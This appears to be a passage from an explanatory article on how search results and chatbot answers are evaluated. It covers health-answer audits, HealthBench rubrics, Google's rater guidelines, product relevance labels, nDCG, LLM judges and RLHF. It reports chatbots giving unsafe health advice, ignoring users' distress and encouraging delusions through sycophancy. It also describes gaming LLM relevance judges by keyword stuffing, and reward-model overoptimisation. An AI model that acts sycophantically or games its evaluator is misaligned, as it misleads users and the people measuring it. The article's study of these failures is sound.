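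The true share of unsupported claims may be lower, because the software did not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5 per cent. Weather forecasts also counted as unsupported when the cited page had changed before the software read it.

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 per cent of claims in health overviews, the best result of any subject, though they collected only 74 of these overviews. This does not conflict with the Guardian's findings about the liver tests, because the check only looks for the overview's claims in the cited pages and does not look for what the overview left out. Suppose a cited page gives the range for men in one paragraph and explains in another that women have a lower limit. An overview that copies only the range for men has made a claim that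 the page supports. If the page never mentions women, even a careful comparison of the two texts would not reveal the omission.

Xu and colleagues report "omission" as the most common fault, but they use the word for information in the overview that is missing from the cited pages. The liver summary had a different problem, because it left out information the reader needed.

Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support for health answers, estimating that the cited pages backed only 57 per cent of the statements they could check, after correcting for a checking model that was stricter than human coders. Part of the difference from the earlier audit may come from the questions, which were longer and harder than trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues also compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited.

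In both audits, good citations were a poor guide to other kinds of quality. In the health audit, overviews with better-supported statements were no more complete by doctors' standards than the rest. Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them.

### What doctors wanted the answers to include

The doctors' standards came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and The Decoder reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create it. For each conversation, doctors wrote a rubric, a list of criteria that says what a good reply to that particular user should include and avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In one rubric, a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. In another, it loses 8 for recommending a double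 dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

A rubric can therefore penalise an answer for omissions, which a citation check cannot do. An invented rubric for the liver question shows how.

| Criterion | Points | Figures only | Figures and reassurance | Figures and a caveat | Figures, a caveat and a question |
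|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a typical range | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains that the range depends on sex, age and laboratory | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks for the user's result and details | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| States that a normal result rules out liver disease | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 20% | −33% | 67% | 100% |

The bare figures score 20 per cent even if they are accurate. The caveat raises the score more than the question does. This seems reasonable for a search summary, because a reader who learns that the range varies can compare her result with the range printed on her report without telling Google anything.

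HealthBench deals with missing context in two ways. One of its seven themes, context seeking, contains incomplete questions to which a good reply responds by noticing the gap and asking for details. Context awareness is also one of five qualities that the criteria measure, along with accuracy, completeness, communication and following instructions, so a rubric in any theme can give points for it. (Developers can use rubrics to train chatbots as well as to test them.)

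Google's overviews scored 38 per cent of the available points in Agnoli and colleagues' audit, with 54 per cent for accuracy, 32 per cent for context awareness and 22 per cent for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89 per cent of the lost points were for omissions and only 11 per cent for errors.

Some HealthBench criteria are general and apply to many conversations, such as referring an emergency to urgent care, while others are specific to one conversation. On accuracy and completeness, the overviews met 91 per cent of the general criteria but only 43 per cent of the specific ones. They were good at giving advice that suits almost anyone, but much worse at giving the information the doctors thought a particular person needed.

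The overviews did worst on HealthBench's global health theme, where good advice has to fit local guidelines and conditions. They earned under 20 per cent of the accuracy and completeness points there, compared with 62 per cent for emergency referrals. The researchers ran every search as if from the United States, which may have widened the gap.

Doctors had also listed specific mistakes to avoid, such as suggesting that blood levels be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. When a rubric listed such mistakes, 22 per cent of the overviews made at least one of them. A general check for factual errors passed 93 per cent of overviews, but 28 per cent of those that passed had made a listed mistake. Graders apparently overlook some errors unless a doctor has named them in advance.

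These scores probably make the overviews look somewhat worse than they are. The doctors wrote their rubrics for chatbot replies, which are usually longer than a search summary. HealthBench also contains whole conversations, which Agnoli and colleagues pasted into the search box, each as a single query. But using only short, single questions left the score for accuracy and completeness almost unchanged, at just under 40 per cent.

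The quality of the rubrics is limited by how much doctors agree about what matters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between GPT-4.1, the automatic grader, and the doctors was 0.71, compared with 0.68 among the doctors themselves. The grader is therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, but a reply's score may partly depend on which doctor wrote the rubric.

When OpenAI released HealthBench, it said its o3 and GPT-4.1 models outscored doctors' replies. The Decoder also describes a worst-case measure, which scores the least helpful reply a model gives. This measure matters in medicine because one bad answer can outweigh dozens of good ones, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models still needed to improve on it.

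### Questions designed to strain a chatbot

Unlike HealthBench, which is meant to imitate ordinary conversations, a widely reported audit in the journal BMJ Open was designed to make chatbots fail. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers. HealthDay (2026) reports that they rated 30 per cent of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic.

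The researchers chose prompts that would push the models towards misinformation or unsafe advice, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), so the results don't show that half of all chatbot health answers are bad. They also tested free versions, according to Particle.news' *BMJ Open Audit Finds Consumer AI Chatbots Frequently Give Problematic Health Advice*, and those versions were already old when the results came out in April 2026. PsyPost lists ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 2 among the models tested.

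The ratings also mix errors with missing context, because an answer could count as problematic if it was false or if it could mislead. The chatbots often sounded confident but left out important caveats, HealthDay notes, and open-ended questions produced more inaccurate or misleading answers. Some replies about cancer created a false balance by listing unproven alternatives alongside chemotherapy. People may really use every treatment on such a list, but a patient can't choose safely between them without knowing which ones work.

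The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts, according to ScienceAlert. It also reports that Grok did worst, with 58 per cent of its answers rated problematic, compared with 50 per cent for Meta AI. With 50 answers each, that is a difference of four answers, which is too small to rank the two.

### Where people and chatbots lose information

In all these tests, the researchers decided what to tell the model, whereas outside a test a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and then use the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

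Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on what the person should do in each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate. The participants then played the patient. Some had to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest could use whatever they normally would, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

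Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. Compared with those participants, people without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so it is possible to see how much was lost at each step.

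| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participants who named one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first column to the second is 18 to 32 percentage points, and much of it probably comes from details that participants didn't pass on. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, although the scenario had supplied all of this. A real patient would first have to notice such details.

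For every model, the drop from the second column to the third is at least 31 points and larger than the first drop. In these cases, the relevant condition had appeared in the conversation, but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were right. It would be unfair to blame carelessness, because participants had to choose from a short list of mostly wrong answers and lacked the context to prefer one condition to another. Their final choices were right only slightly more often than the models' suggestions.

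Participants with a chatbot were also no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and fewer than 44.2 per cent of them chose correctly. The models alone were right only 56.3 per cent of the time, so better communication would not have solved the whole problem.

Two conversations about the headache show how much one detail can matter. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the headache had come on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and the model correctly sent that person for emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent replies to very similar messages, but the second message also lacked a detail that the model could have asked about. Even without that detail, the symptoms the second participant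 reported were enough to warrant urgent help, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can indicate meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario.

Other replies got the user's location wrong or focused on an irrelevant detail. One recommended a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number to a user in Britain. Another expanded on the user's mention of "Saudi Arabia" even though it was not central to the case, which resembles over-application.

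Standard tests would not have predicted these failures. The models typically reached the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored under 20. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, 60.7 per cent of the simulated patients identified a relevant condition. Scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients were no easier for real people. The earlier experiments in which simulated users answered chatbots' questions may therefore overstate how much it helps when a chatbot asks questions.

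The trial ran from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Their questions may be better, and their explanations of which condition is most likely may be clearer. But the models in the trial could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more medical knowledge alone would do little to close the gap. A new trial with real people would be the best way to find out whether the gap has narrowed.

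### When a factual answer misses distress

Sometimes the user does supply the vital context and the chatbot fails to act on it. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots as therapists. They first drew up standards from ten guidelines and manuals for mental health professionals in the United States and Britain. By these standards, a therapist should not go along with delusions or enable suicidal thinking, and should redirect a client when necessary.

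One kind of test gave chatbots a message that combined signs of distress with a factual question. Some chatbots answered the question and did not respond to the distress. Such an answer can be accurate and on topic, so it could pass both a fact-check and a search engine's relevance scoring. A therapist would recognise that the distress changes what the person needs, and would respond to it first.

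Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models also responded inappropriately, as of early 2025. They suggest that chatbots encourage delusions because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Chatbots may ignore distress for a simpler reason, since a direct question prompts a direct answer, much as the short distance prompted the advice to walk to the car wash.

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake. Most people who ask a factual question want only the fact, and giving all of them crisis advice would be tiresome and sometimes insulting. A test with paired messages, like the one Li and colleagues built for everyday choices, could detect both mistakes.

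Some people find chatbots helpful for their mental health. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with diagnosed conditions who used language models. Almost half had turned to them for support, and more than half of that group found it helpful, while 9 per cent had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. The researchers also discuss a four-week trial of a chatbot called Therabot, which reduced symptoms of a few common conditions more than being on a waiting list did. But the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians read every message Therabot sent so they could correct bad advice.

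## How human judgements correct search results

HealthBench's doctors wrote a new rubric for each conversation. Search companies have long paid people to make a simpler judgement, in which a rater grades one result for a query. This grade is called a relevance label. Engineers combine many labels into a score for the whole search engine. When they change how it ranks results, they keep the change if the score goes up. Raters' labels can therefore move nicotine patches down the results for "cigarettes" or keep them at the top.

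### What Google asks its raters to judge

Google publishes the manual it gives its raters, who all work for outside firms. The current edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, the manual is 182 pages long, and Google put the number of raters at about 16,000 in 2023.

Each task shows a query with a language and country, and sometimes a more exact location. Before grading, the rater must work out what people who type the query mean and what they are trying to do. The guidelines rank the possible meanings by how many users intend them. A dominant interpretation is what most users mean, and a common one is what many or some mean. A reasonable minor interpretation helps fewer people but still belongs in the results. The lowest ranks are unlikely interpretations and then "no chance" ones, such as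 reading "hot dog" as an overheated pet.

A query with one meaning can still have several intents. People who type "walmart" may want the nearest shop, the website or news about the company. Under the guidelines, raters should lean towards accepting an intent as reasonable, because so many people search for so many different things.

Location matters when people in different places would want different things from the same search. In most of America "verbena" is a plant, but in Austin, Texas, it is also a popular restaurant. Someone in Illinois who needs a possum removed from the attic can't use a pest control company in Australia, even if the company has a good website.

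The rater then grades the result on a scale called Needs Met.

| Grade | When it applies | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | Nearly all users want one specific result, and this is it | Amazon's website for "amazon" |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a dominant, common or reasonable minor intent | A shop with a wide choice for "kids backpacks" |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for such an intent, but less satisfying | A 14-second video for "emperor penguin" |
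| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for such an intent, or helpful for an unlikely one | A page about an obscure 1984 film for "hot dog" |
| Fails to Meet | Unhelpful to all or almost all users | Subaru's homepage for "german cars" |

The guidelines give an example similar to the nicotine patches. Someone in Warrington, Pennsylvania, searches for "go kart for sale" and gets three nearby arcades where people can ride go-karts. The arcades are on topic and in the right place, but they don't sell go-karts, so the grade is Fails to Meet. By the same reasoning, nicotine patches get that grade for the query "cigarettes for sale".

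The single word "cigarettes" is harder to grade. A very helpful page of nicotine patches could earn Highly Meets if quitting is a reasonable minor intent, but Slightly Meets at best if it is an unlikely one. Google expanded its advice on minor intents in January 2025, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) reports, but no manual can specify how many people who type "cigarettes" hope to quit, so the rater has to estimate that from web research and common sense. The guidelines sensibly warn against relying on Google's own top results for this research, since a query may have meanings that those results don't show.

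A separate grade, Page Quality, covers how well a page achieves its purpose and how far people can trust it, regardless of the query. A high Page Quality grade doesn't make up for a useless result. If someone asks how many octaves a guitar has and the answer gives the number for a piano, the result fails even if it links to an excellent page about pianos.

The manual also notes that a brief answer on a subject such as health can mislead, and that completeness may be critically important in such cases. A rater could have marked down Google's summary of liver test ranges as incomplete, but only if they knew that the range differs between men and women. Google asks raters to represent ordinary users in their area, who might well not know this.

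### What a rating can and cannot change

Google uses human ratings to measure how well its search engine works and to provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results. According to the guidelines, no single rating can directly move a page up or down, because people could never rate every page on the web. Google also tells website owners that ratings "don't directly influence ranking," as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*.

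Rijo reports that, according to court records, rater data also helps to train some of Google's systems. This is compatible with Google's statement because of the word "directly". A low grade for one page of patches doesn't demote that page, but a system trained on many such grades may learn to rank quitting aids lower for similar queries, including ones no rater has seen.

Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, told a federal court in 2023 how Google uses ratings to measure search quality. According to Rijo's summary of his testimony, Google averages the ratings for each query, then averages across a sample of queries to get an "information satisfaction" score between 0 and 100. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia altogether would lower the score by about half a point. A change that fixed only the search for "cigarettes" would be too small to detect in that score, so engineers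 also need tests aimed at particular kinds of query.

In one such test, Google explains, raters see the current results side by side with those from a proposed change and review how well the pages in each set match the query. Developers of chatbots use similar comparisons between two replies. Data scientists, product managers and engineers review the evidence before a change goes live, according to Google's overview of the programme, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). Rijo counts 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic. Google made 4,781 changes that year. One change may go through several tests, so a success rate can't be calculated from these figures.

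### Where a patch belongs among Amazon's labels

Shops need to know whether a product could replace the one the customer wanted. Amazon's Shopping Queries Dataset, which researchers widely use to train and test product search, has four labels for this. Its ranking portion contains 48,300 queries and 1,118,011 judgements, about 23 products per query, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2023 Product Product Search Track* (2023). The definitions and examples below come from *eCeLLM* (2024), which trained language models on the data, and the shares come from *A Semantic Alignment System for Multilingual Query-Product Retrieval* (2022).

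| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Satisfies everything the query specifies | A matching bottle for "plastic water bottle 24oz" | 62.8% |
| Substitute | Misses some aspect, but can do the same job | A fleece for "sweater" | 23.3% |
| Complement | Doesn't fulfil the query, but goes with an exact item | Track pants for "running shoes" | 3.2% |
| Irrelevant | Unrelated, or misses a central aspect | Wheat bread for "gluten-free bread" | 10.8% |

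A lighter is plainly a complement to cigarettes. A nicotine patch can't be an exact match unless the labeller assumes the customer wants to quit and reads the query as "something for my cigarette habit". Nor is it a complement, since people use it in place of cigarettes.

That leaves "substitute" and "irrelevant". A patch could be a substitute because a smoker on a long flight might accept it for its nicotine. The wheat bread example supports "irrelevant", since wheat bread can do most of the jobs of gluten-free bread but lacks the property the customer asked for. A patch has the same problem if the central aspect of a cigarette is that people smoke it. "Substitute" seems the better label for the bare query, because the patch does part of the same job and the query doesn't rule it out. For "cigarettes for a party", "irrelevant" would be the better label.

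### How the label changes the score

The usual measure of a ranking is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Each label earns a number of points, called its gain, and the measure divides the gain by a discount that grows with the position in the list, because fewer people look further down:

DCG = g₁/log₂ 2 + g₂/log₂ 3 + g₃/log₂ 4 + …

Here g₁ is the gain of the first result, g₂ that of the second, and so on. The three discounts shown are 1, about 1.58 and 2. The nDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order of the same products, so a perfect ranking has an nDCG of 1.

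Amazon's dataset was the basis of a public contest in 2022, the KDD Cup. The organisers set the gains at 1 for exact, 0.1 for substitute, 0.01 for complement and 0 for irrelevant, as one entry, *Some Practice for Improving the Search Results of E-commerce* (2022), reports. Suppose a shop that does stock cigarettes ranks a patch first, a lighter second and the cigarettes third. With the patch labelled a substitute, the sums are

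DCG = 0.1/1 + 0.01/1.58 + 1/2 = 0.606

best DCG = 1/1 + 0.1/1.58 + 0.01/2 = 1.068

nDCG = 0.606 / 1.068 = 0.57

If the labeller calls the patch exact, the DCG is 1.506 out of a best possible 1.636, so the nDCG is 0.92. The customer sees the same three products in the same order under either label, but the engineers now see a search that works well instead of one with a serious fault.

The gain assigned to each label matters as much as the label itself. *Learning Multiresolution Relevance for Hierarchical Generative Retrieval* (2026) uses the same four labels with gains of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

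| Label given to the patch | nDCG with gains 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0 | nDCG with gains 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Substitute | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Complement | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.59 |

With the contest's gains, disagreement over whether a patch is a substitute or irrelevant changes the score by only 0.07, and the score depends mainly on whether anyone labels the patch exact. With the gentler gains, the same disagreement changes the score by 0.28. Neither set suits every query. A fleece may be two-thirds as useful as a sweater to someone who is cold, but a patch is much less useful than that to someone who wants to smoke.

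Giving each product a single label also ignores differences in what searchers want. For someone who wants to quit, the patch is exact and the other two products are irrelevant, so the patch-first ranking scores 1. If 55 per cent of searchers want to buy and 45 per cent want to quit, as in the earlier example, that ranking averages 0.55 × 0.57 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.76. Putting the cigarettes first and the patch second scores 1 for the buyers and 0.63 for the quitters, an average of 0.83. This order is better overall but serves the quitters, almost half the searchers, less well, and a score based on one label per product would not show this.

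The nDCG doesn't measure whether the shop stocks what the buyer wants. If the shop has no cigarettes and lists the patch above the lighter, the nDCG is a perfect 1 because that is the best possible order of the products it has, even though the buyer has found nothing she wants. To detect this, engineers have to look at the labels themselves, for instance by counting the queries with no exact result.

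To see how a label can lead to a change, suppose the shop has only just started selling cigarettes, and its ranking formula is similarity plus w times past sales, with w set at 1. The similarities are the same as in the earlier example.

| Product | Similarity | Past sales | Total with w = 1 | Total with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine patch | 0.64 | 0.9 | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| Lighter | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
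| Cigarettes | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

The patch ranks first because the cigarettes have hardly had time to sell. An engineer who tries w = 0.3 gets the order cigarettes, patch, lighter, and the nDCG for this query rises to 1. If the labeller had called the patch exact, the nDCG would have started at 0.92, so the gain would have been smaller. The engineer will make the change if the average over all the test queries also improves, but losses on some queries can easily cancel small gains on others. Many companies use a program to search for the best weights, but it learns from the same labels.

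### Raters compared with clicks and purchases

Raters are slow and expensive, while customers produce clicks and purchases all day at no extra cost. Customers also know why they are searching, which raters have to guess. For this reason, Instacart relied on purchases to correct its results for "protein".

Clicks can mislead, however, because people click only on results they notice. Suppose 100 shoppers all look at the first result, a patch, and 10 click on it. Only 30 look as far as the third result, the cigarettes, and 9 of them click. The patch gets more clicks, but only 10 per cent of the people who looked at it clicked, compared with 30 per cent for the cigarettes. If engineers train the ranking on raw clicks, the patch stays first because more people look at the first result. They can correct for this by dividing each result's clicks by the share of people who looked at it. They have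 to estimate that share, for example by swapping results at random for a few customers.

The reason for a click is also unclear. Someone may open the patch's page by mistake or out of curiosity. The journalist who wants the price of a packet can read it in the list and leave without clicking, which looks the same in the data as giving up. Purchases are better evidence of what people wanted, but they leave out everyone who bought elsewhere and are of little use for judging searches for information.

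Some faults never show up in users' behaviour. One example in Google's guidelines is a result with a wrong phone number for Air Canada. A rater who follows the instructions checks the number on the airline's website and fails the result, but a user has no reason to doubt it until the call goes wrong, after the search has ended. The woman who reads that her liver result is normal may close the page satisfied, and a system trained on her behaviour would count that as a success.

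Raters can also judge a result before any customer sees it. This makes them useful for rare queries and for changes that a company would not want to test on the public. *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper from the central European online marketplace Allegro, adds that live tests show whether a change affects business figures but don't directly measure how relevant each result is. If a shop earned more from patches than from cigarettes, a live test judged by revenue would favour the patches.

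But raters don't need the go-kart or the cigarettes themselves. They judge what customers want by following the company's instructions. When Google released its full manual in 2015, the company's Mimi Underwood said, "The guidelines reflect what Google thinks search users want." If Google is wrong about that, careful raters will repeat the mistake across thousands of ratings.

### Language models that produce the labels

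Because human labels are expensive, companies have begun to get labels from language models instead. Microsoft was early to do this on a large scale, for its search engine Bing. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) took real searchers' feedback on their own searches and looked for instructions that made a model's labels agree with it. They reported that the model's labels were better than those of hired workers and cost a fraction as much. They also found that paraphrasing the instructions could change the labels' accuracy.

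Later work has moved into shopping. *Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search* (2025) tested models on Amazon's labels, another public dataset and searches at Walmart Mexico. From Amazon's data, the researchers drew 5,000 pairs of queries and products, split equally among the four labels. A model that called everything exact would be right 63 per cent of the time on the full dataset, but only 25 per cent of the time on the balanced sample. The researchers treated Amazon's human labels as correct, so if a person had labelled a patch exact, a model that called it a substitute would lose a mark.

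Allegro reports that it first had about 30 people label more than 380,000 pairs in Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian. Two people labelled each pair independently, and an expert settled any disagreement. The labelling scheme is close to Amazon's but splits substitutes into two grades. Allegro then turned the labellers' instructions into a prompt for a language model and compared the model's labels with the human ones.

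To measure agreement, Allegro mainly uses a version of Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. In one of Allegro's test sets, 82 per cent of the products are exact matches. A model that always answers "exact" agrees with people 82 per cent of the time, but so would chance, and its kappa is zero. Allegro's version also counts a large disagreement, such as exact against irrelevant, more heavily than a small one.

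On Polish searches, a model called PLLuM 8B gave the same label as people for 84 per cent of products, but its kappa was only 0.17, and Allegro rejected it because it exploited the imbalance in the labels. Of the usable models Allegro ran on its own machines, the best was a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 87 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.69. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well in Polish and better in the other three languages, with kappas of 0.58 in Czech, 0.65 in Slovak and 0.73 in Hungarian. Running its own model cut Allegro's costs by about 60 per cent.

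A kappa of 0.69 is most informative when compared with the agreement between two trained people on the same products, and the average hides large differences between labels. The table shows Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results on the test set, where it had 82 per cent exact matches. Precision and recall count a label as right if it matches the human one.

| Label | Products | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
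| Exact | 10,413 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Highly substitutable | 607 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Substitutable | 387 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Complementary | 719 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Irrelevant | 480 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Hard to say | 43 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Allegro emphasises the model's trouble with the two grades of substitute, but it did hardly better on irrelevant products, missing more than half of them. It would probably label a packet of cigarettes and a lighter correctly and be least reliable on the patch, where the choice is between substitute and irrelevant. The model also used "hard to say" about 300 times, while people used it for only 43 products.

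Allegro's experiments with the prompt show how much still depends on people. Removing the worked examples improved the results, but removing the rules and step-by-step instructions made them much worse. Some of these rules are decisions that no model could deduce. A phone case from another manufacturer counts as an exact match, but printer toner from another manufacturer is only highly substitutable. Someone at a shop would have to make a similar decision about patches, which the model would then apply to every search.

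### The dispute over replacing people

Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation at America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued against using language models to judge relevance in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). He argues that a test cannot show that a search engine is better than whoever labelled the results. If a new engine finds a good result that the judging model fails to recognise, the engine's score goes down.

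The problem becomes circular when similar models do the ranking and the judging. Suppose the judge labels both the patch and the cigarettes exact, and a developer uses the same model to rank the products in the order patch, cigarettes, lighter. The nDCG is a perfect 1 by the judge's labels, but 0.69 by the labels of a person who calls the patch a substitute. The more closely the search engine copies the judge, the higher it scores, whether or not customers are better off.

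In a large evaluation in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues found that competing search systems ranked in much the same order whether a model or people labelled the results. They concluded that model labels could replace human ones in tests of this kind. Clarke and Dietz disagreed in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024). They had entered a system designed to exploit the automatic judge and showed how easily it could get an inflated score. Agreement between model and human labels on systems built in good faith is therefore weak evidence that the two will still agree once developers start to optimise for the automatic judge.

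Models can also mistake matching words for relevance, an error that raters' manuals warn against. Alaofi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, inserted the words of a query into irrelevant passages, and even into random text. Many of the models then became much more likely to call the passages relevant. Google's guidelines illustrate the error with the query "tooth loss five years old" and a page on tooth loss in pike that happens to contain the words "five years old". On a marketplace, sellers have an incentive to exploit this weakness by filling product names with popular search terms, and the name is the only product information that Allegro's model receives.

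Defenders of automatic labels fairly point out that hired raters also make mistakes and don't know what the searcher wanted. Microsoft's method partly avoids the circularity by checking its model against the judgements of people who had done the searches themselves. Allegro still measures its models against human labels and says it will need more of them as it covers more kinds of search. These checks work only for queries like those people have labelled, so a model that agrees with people on ordinary products may still misjudge the patch.

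A shop would probably do best to let a model label most of the results and have people label a fresh sample, chosen to include the substitutes and irrelevant products where models are weakest. The shop can also test whether the model is just matching words, a known weakness. It takes a product that people have labelled irrelevant to "cigarettes", such as a bag of crisps, adds "goes well with cigarettes" to its name, and has the model label it again. If the label changes to "exact", the model is relying on matching words.

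## How human feedback trains chatbots to follow intent

Relevance labels help engineers reorder products a shop already lists, but a chatbot writes each reply as it goes. So developers use human judgements to adjust the language model's internal numbers, making better replies more likely.

### Why a language model may not answer a question

Before any human feedback, a language model, called a base model at this stage, has learned only to continue text. Given "Where can I buy cigarettes?", it predicts what would probably come next on a page containing that sentence. On a list of frequently asked questions, that could be another question, such as "How old do I have to be to buy them?" On a forum, the person asking might go on to explain that he has just moved to town. An answer is only one of several likely continuations.

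Early users worked around this by writing prompts that an answer would naturally complete, such as "Question: Where can I buy cigarettes? Answer:", or by putting a few answered questions first. OpenAI wanted a model that didn't need these tricks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They adapted GPT-3, a base model whose largest version had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and called the results InstructGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method researchers had first developed for simulated robots and Atari games.

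To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted harmful replies. The training data paired about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, which are good replies that contractors wrote. The model still learns from these by predicting the next token, but the text is now a request followed by an answer. After enough demonstrations, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question, even on a subject that no contractor covered. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although the feedback data contained very little of either.

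Predicting the contractors' exact words was a poor measure of success. After one pass through the demonstrations, the models began getting worse at predicting unseen ones, but people's ratings of their replies kept improving with more passes. OpenAI trained the models for 16 passes.

### Turning choices into scores

A demonstration gives the model one good reply but no example of a bad one. Raters can supply that contrast through a preference comparison, in which they choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The contractors ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts.

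A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any reply a score. The usual formula for linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 makes it 0.73, and a lead of 3 makes it 0.95. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probability, since it depends only on the difference.

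Suppose someone types "cigarettes" to the chatbot of a shop that sells none. Reply A tells her so and offers to show her quitting aids if she wants them. Reply B simply recommends nicotine patches. A partly trained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.8, so it puts the probability that a rater will choose A at

1 / (1 + exp(0.6)) = 0.35

The rater chooses A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, −log 0.35 = 1.04. It would have been 0.44 if the rater had chosen B. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. With a step size of 0.5, A rises to 0.52 and B falls to 0.48, and the probability of choosing A becomes 0.51. In practice, training can't change only these two scores, because it changes internal numbers that also affect the scores of similar replies. This is why the reward model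 can score replies that no rater has seen.

OpenAI's reward models predicted which of two answers a contractor would prefer. They were right 72 per cent of the time for contractors whose choices they had learned from, and 70 per cent of the time for other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so the models had little room to do better.

### Reinforcement learning

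In the last stage, the chatbot writes its own replies to another 31,000 or so prompts. The reward model scores each reply, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Leaving aside one refinement, the training program maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is its score. P_old is the probability that the model gave to the reply after training on demonstrations alone, and P_new is the probability it gives now. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the old model. Developers need it because the reward model only approximates what raters like, and a chatbot trained too hard on the score can end up writing replies that the reward model overrates.

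In the cigarette example, suppose the old model writes reply A 30 per cent of the time and reply B 70 per cent, and that after more comparisons the reward model gives A a lead of 1. If these are the only possible replies, the new odds of A that maximise the formula are

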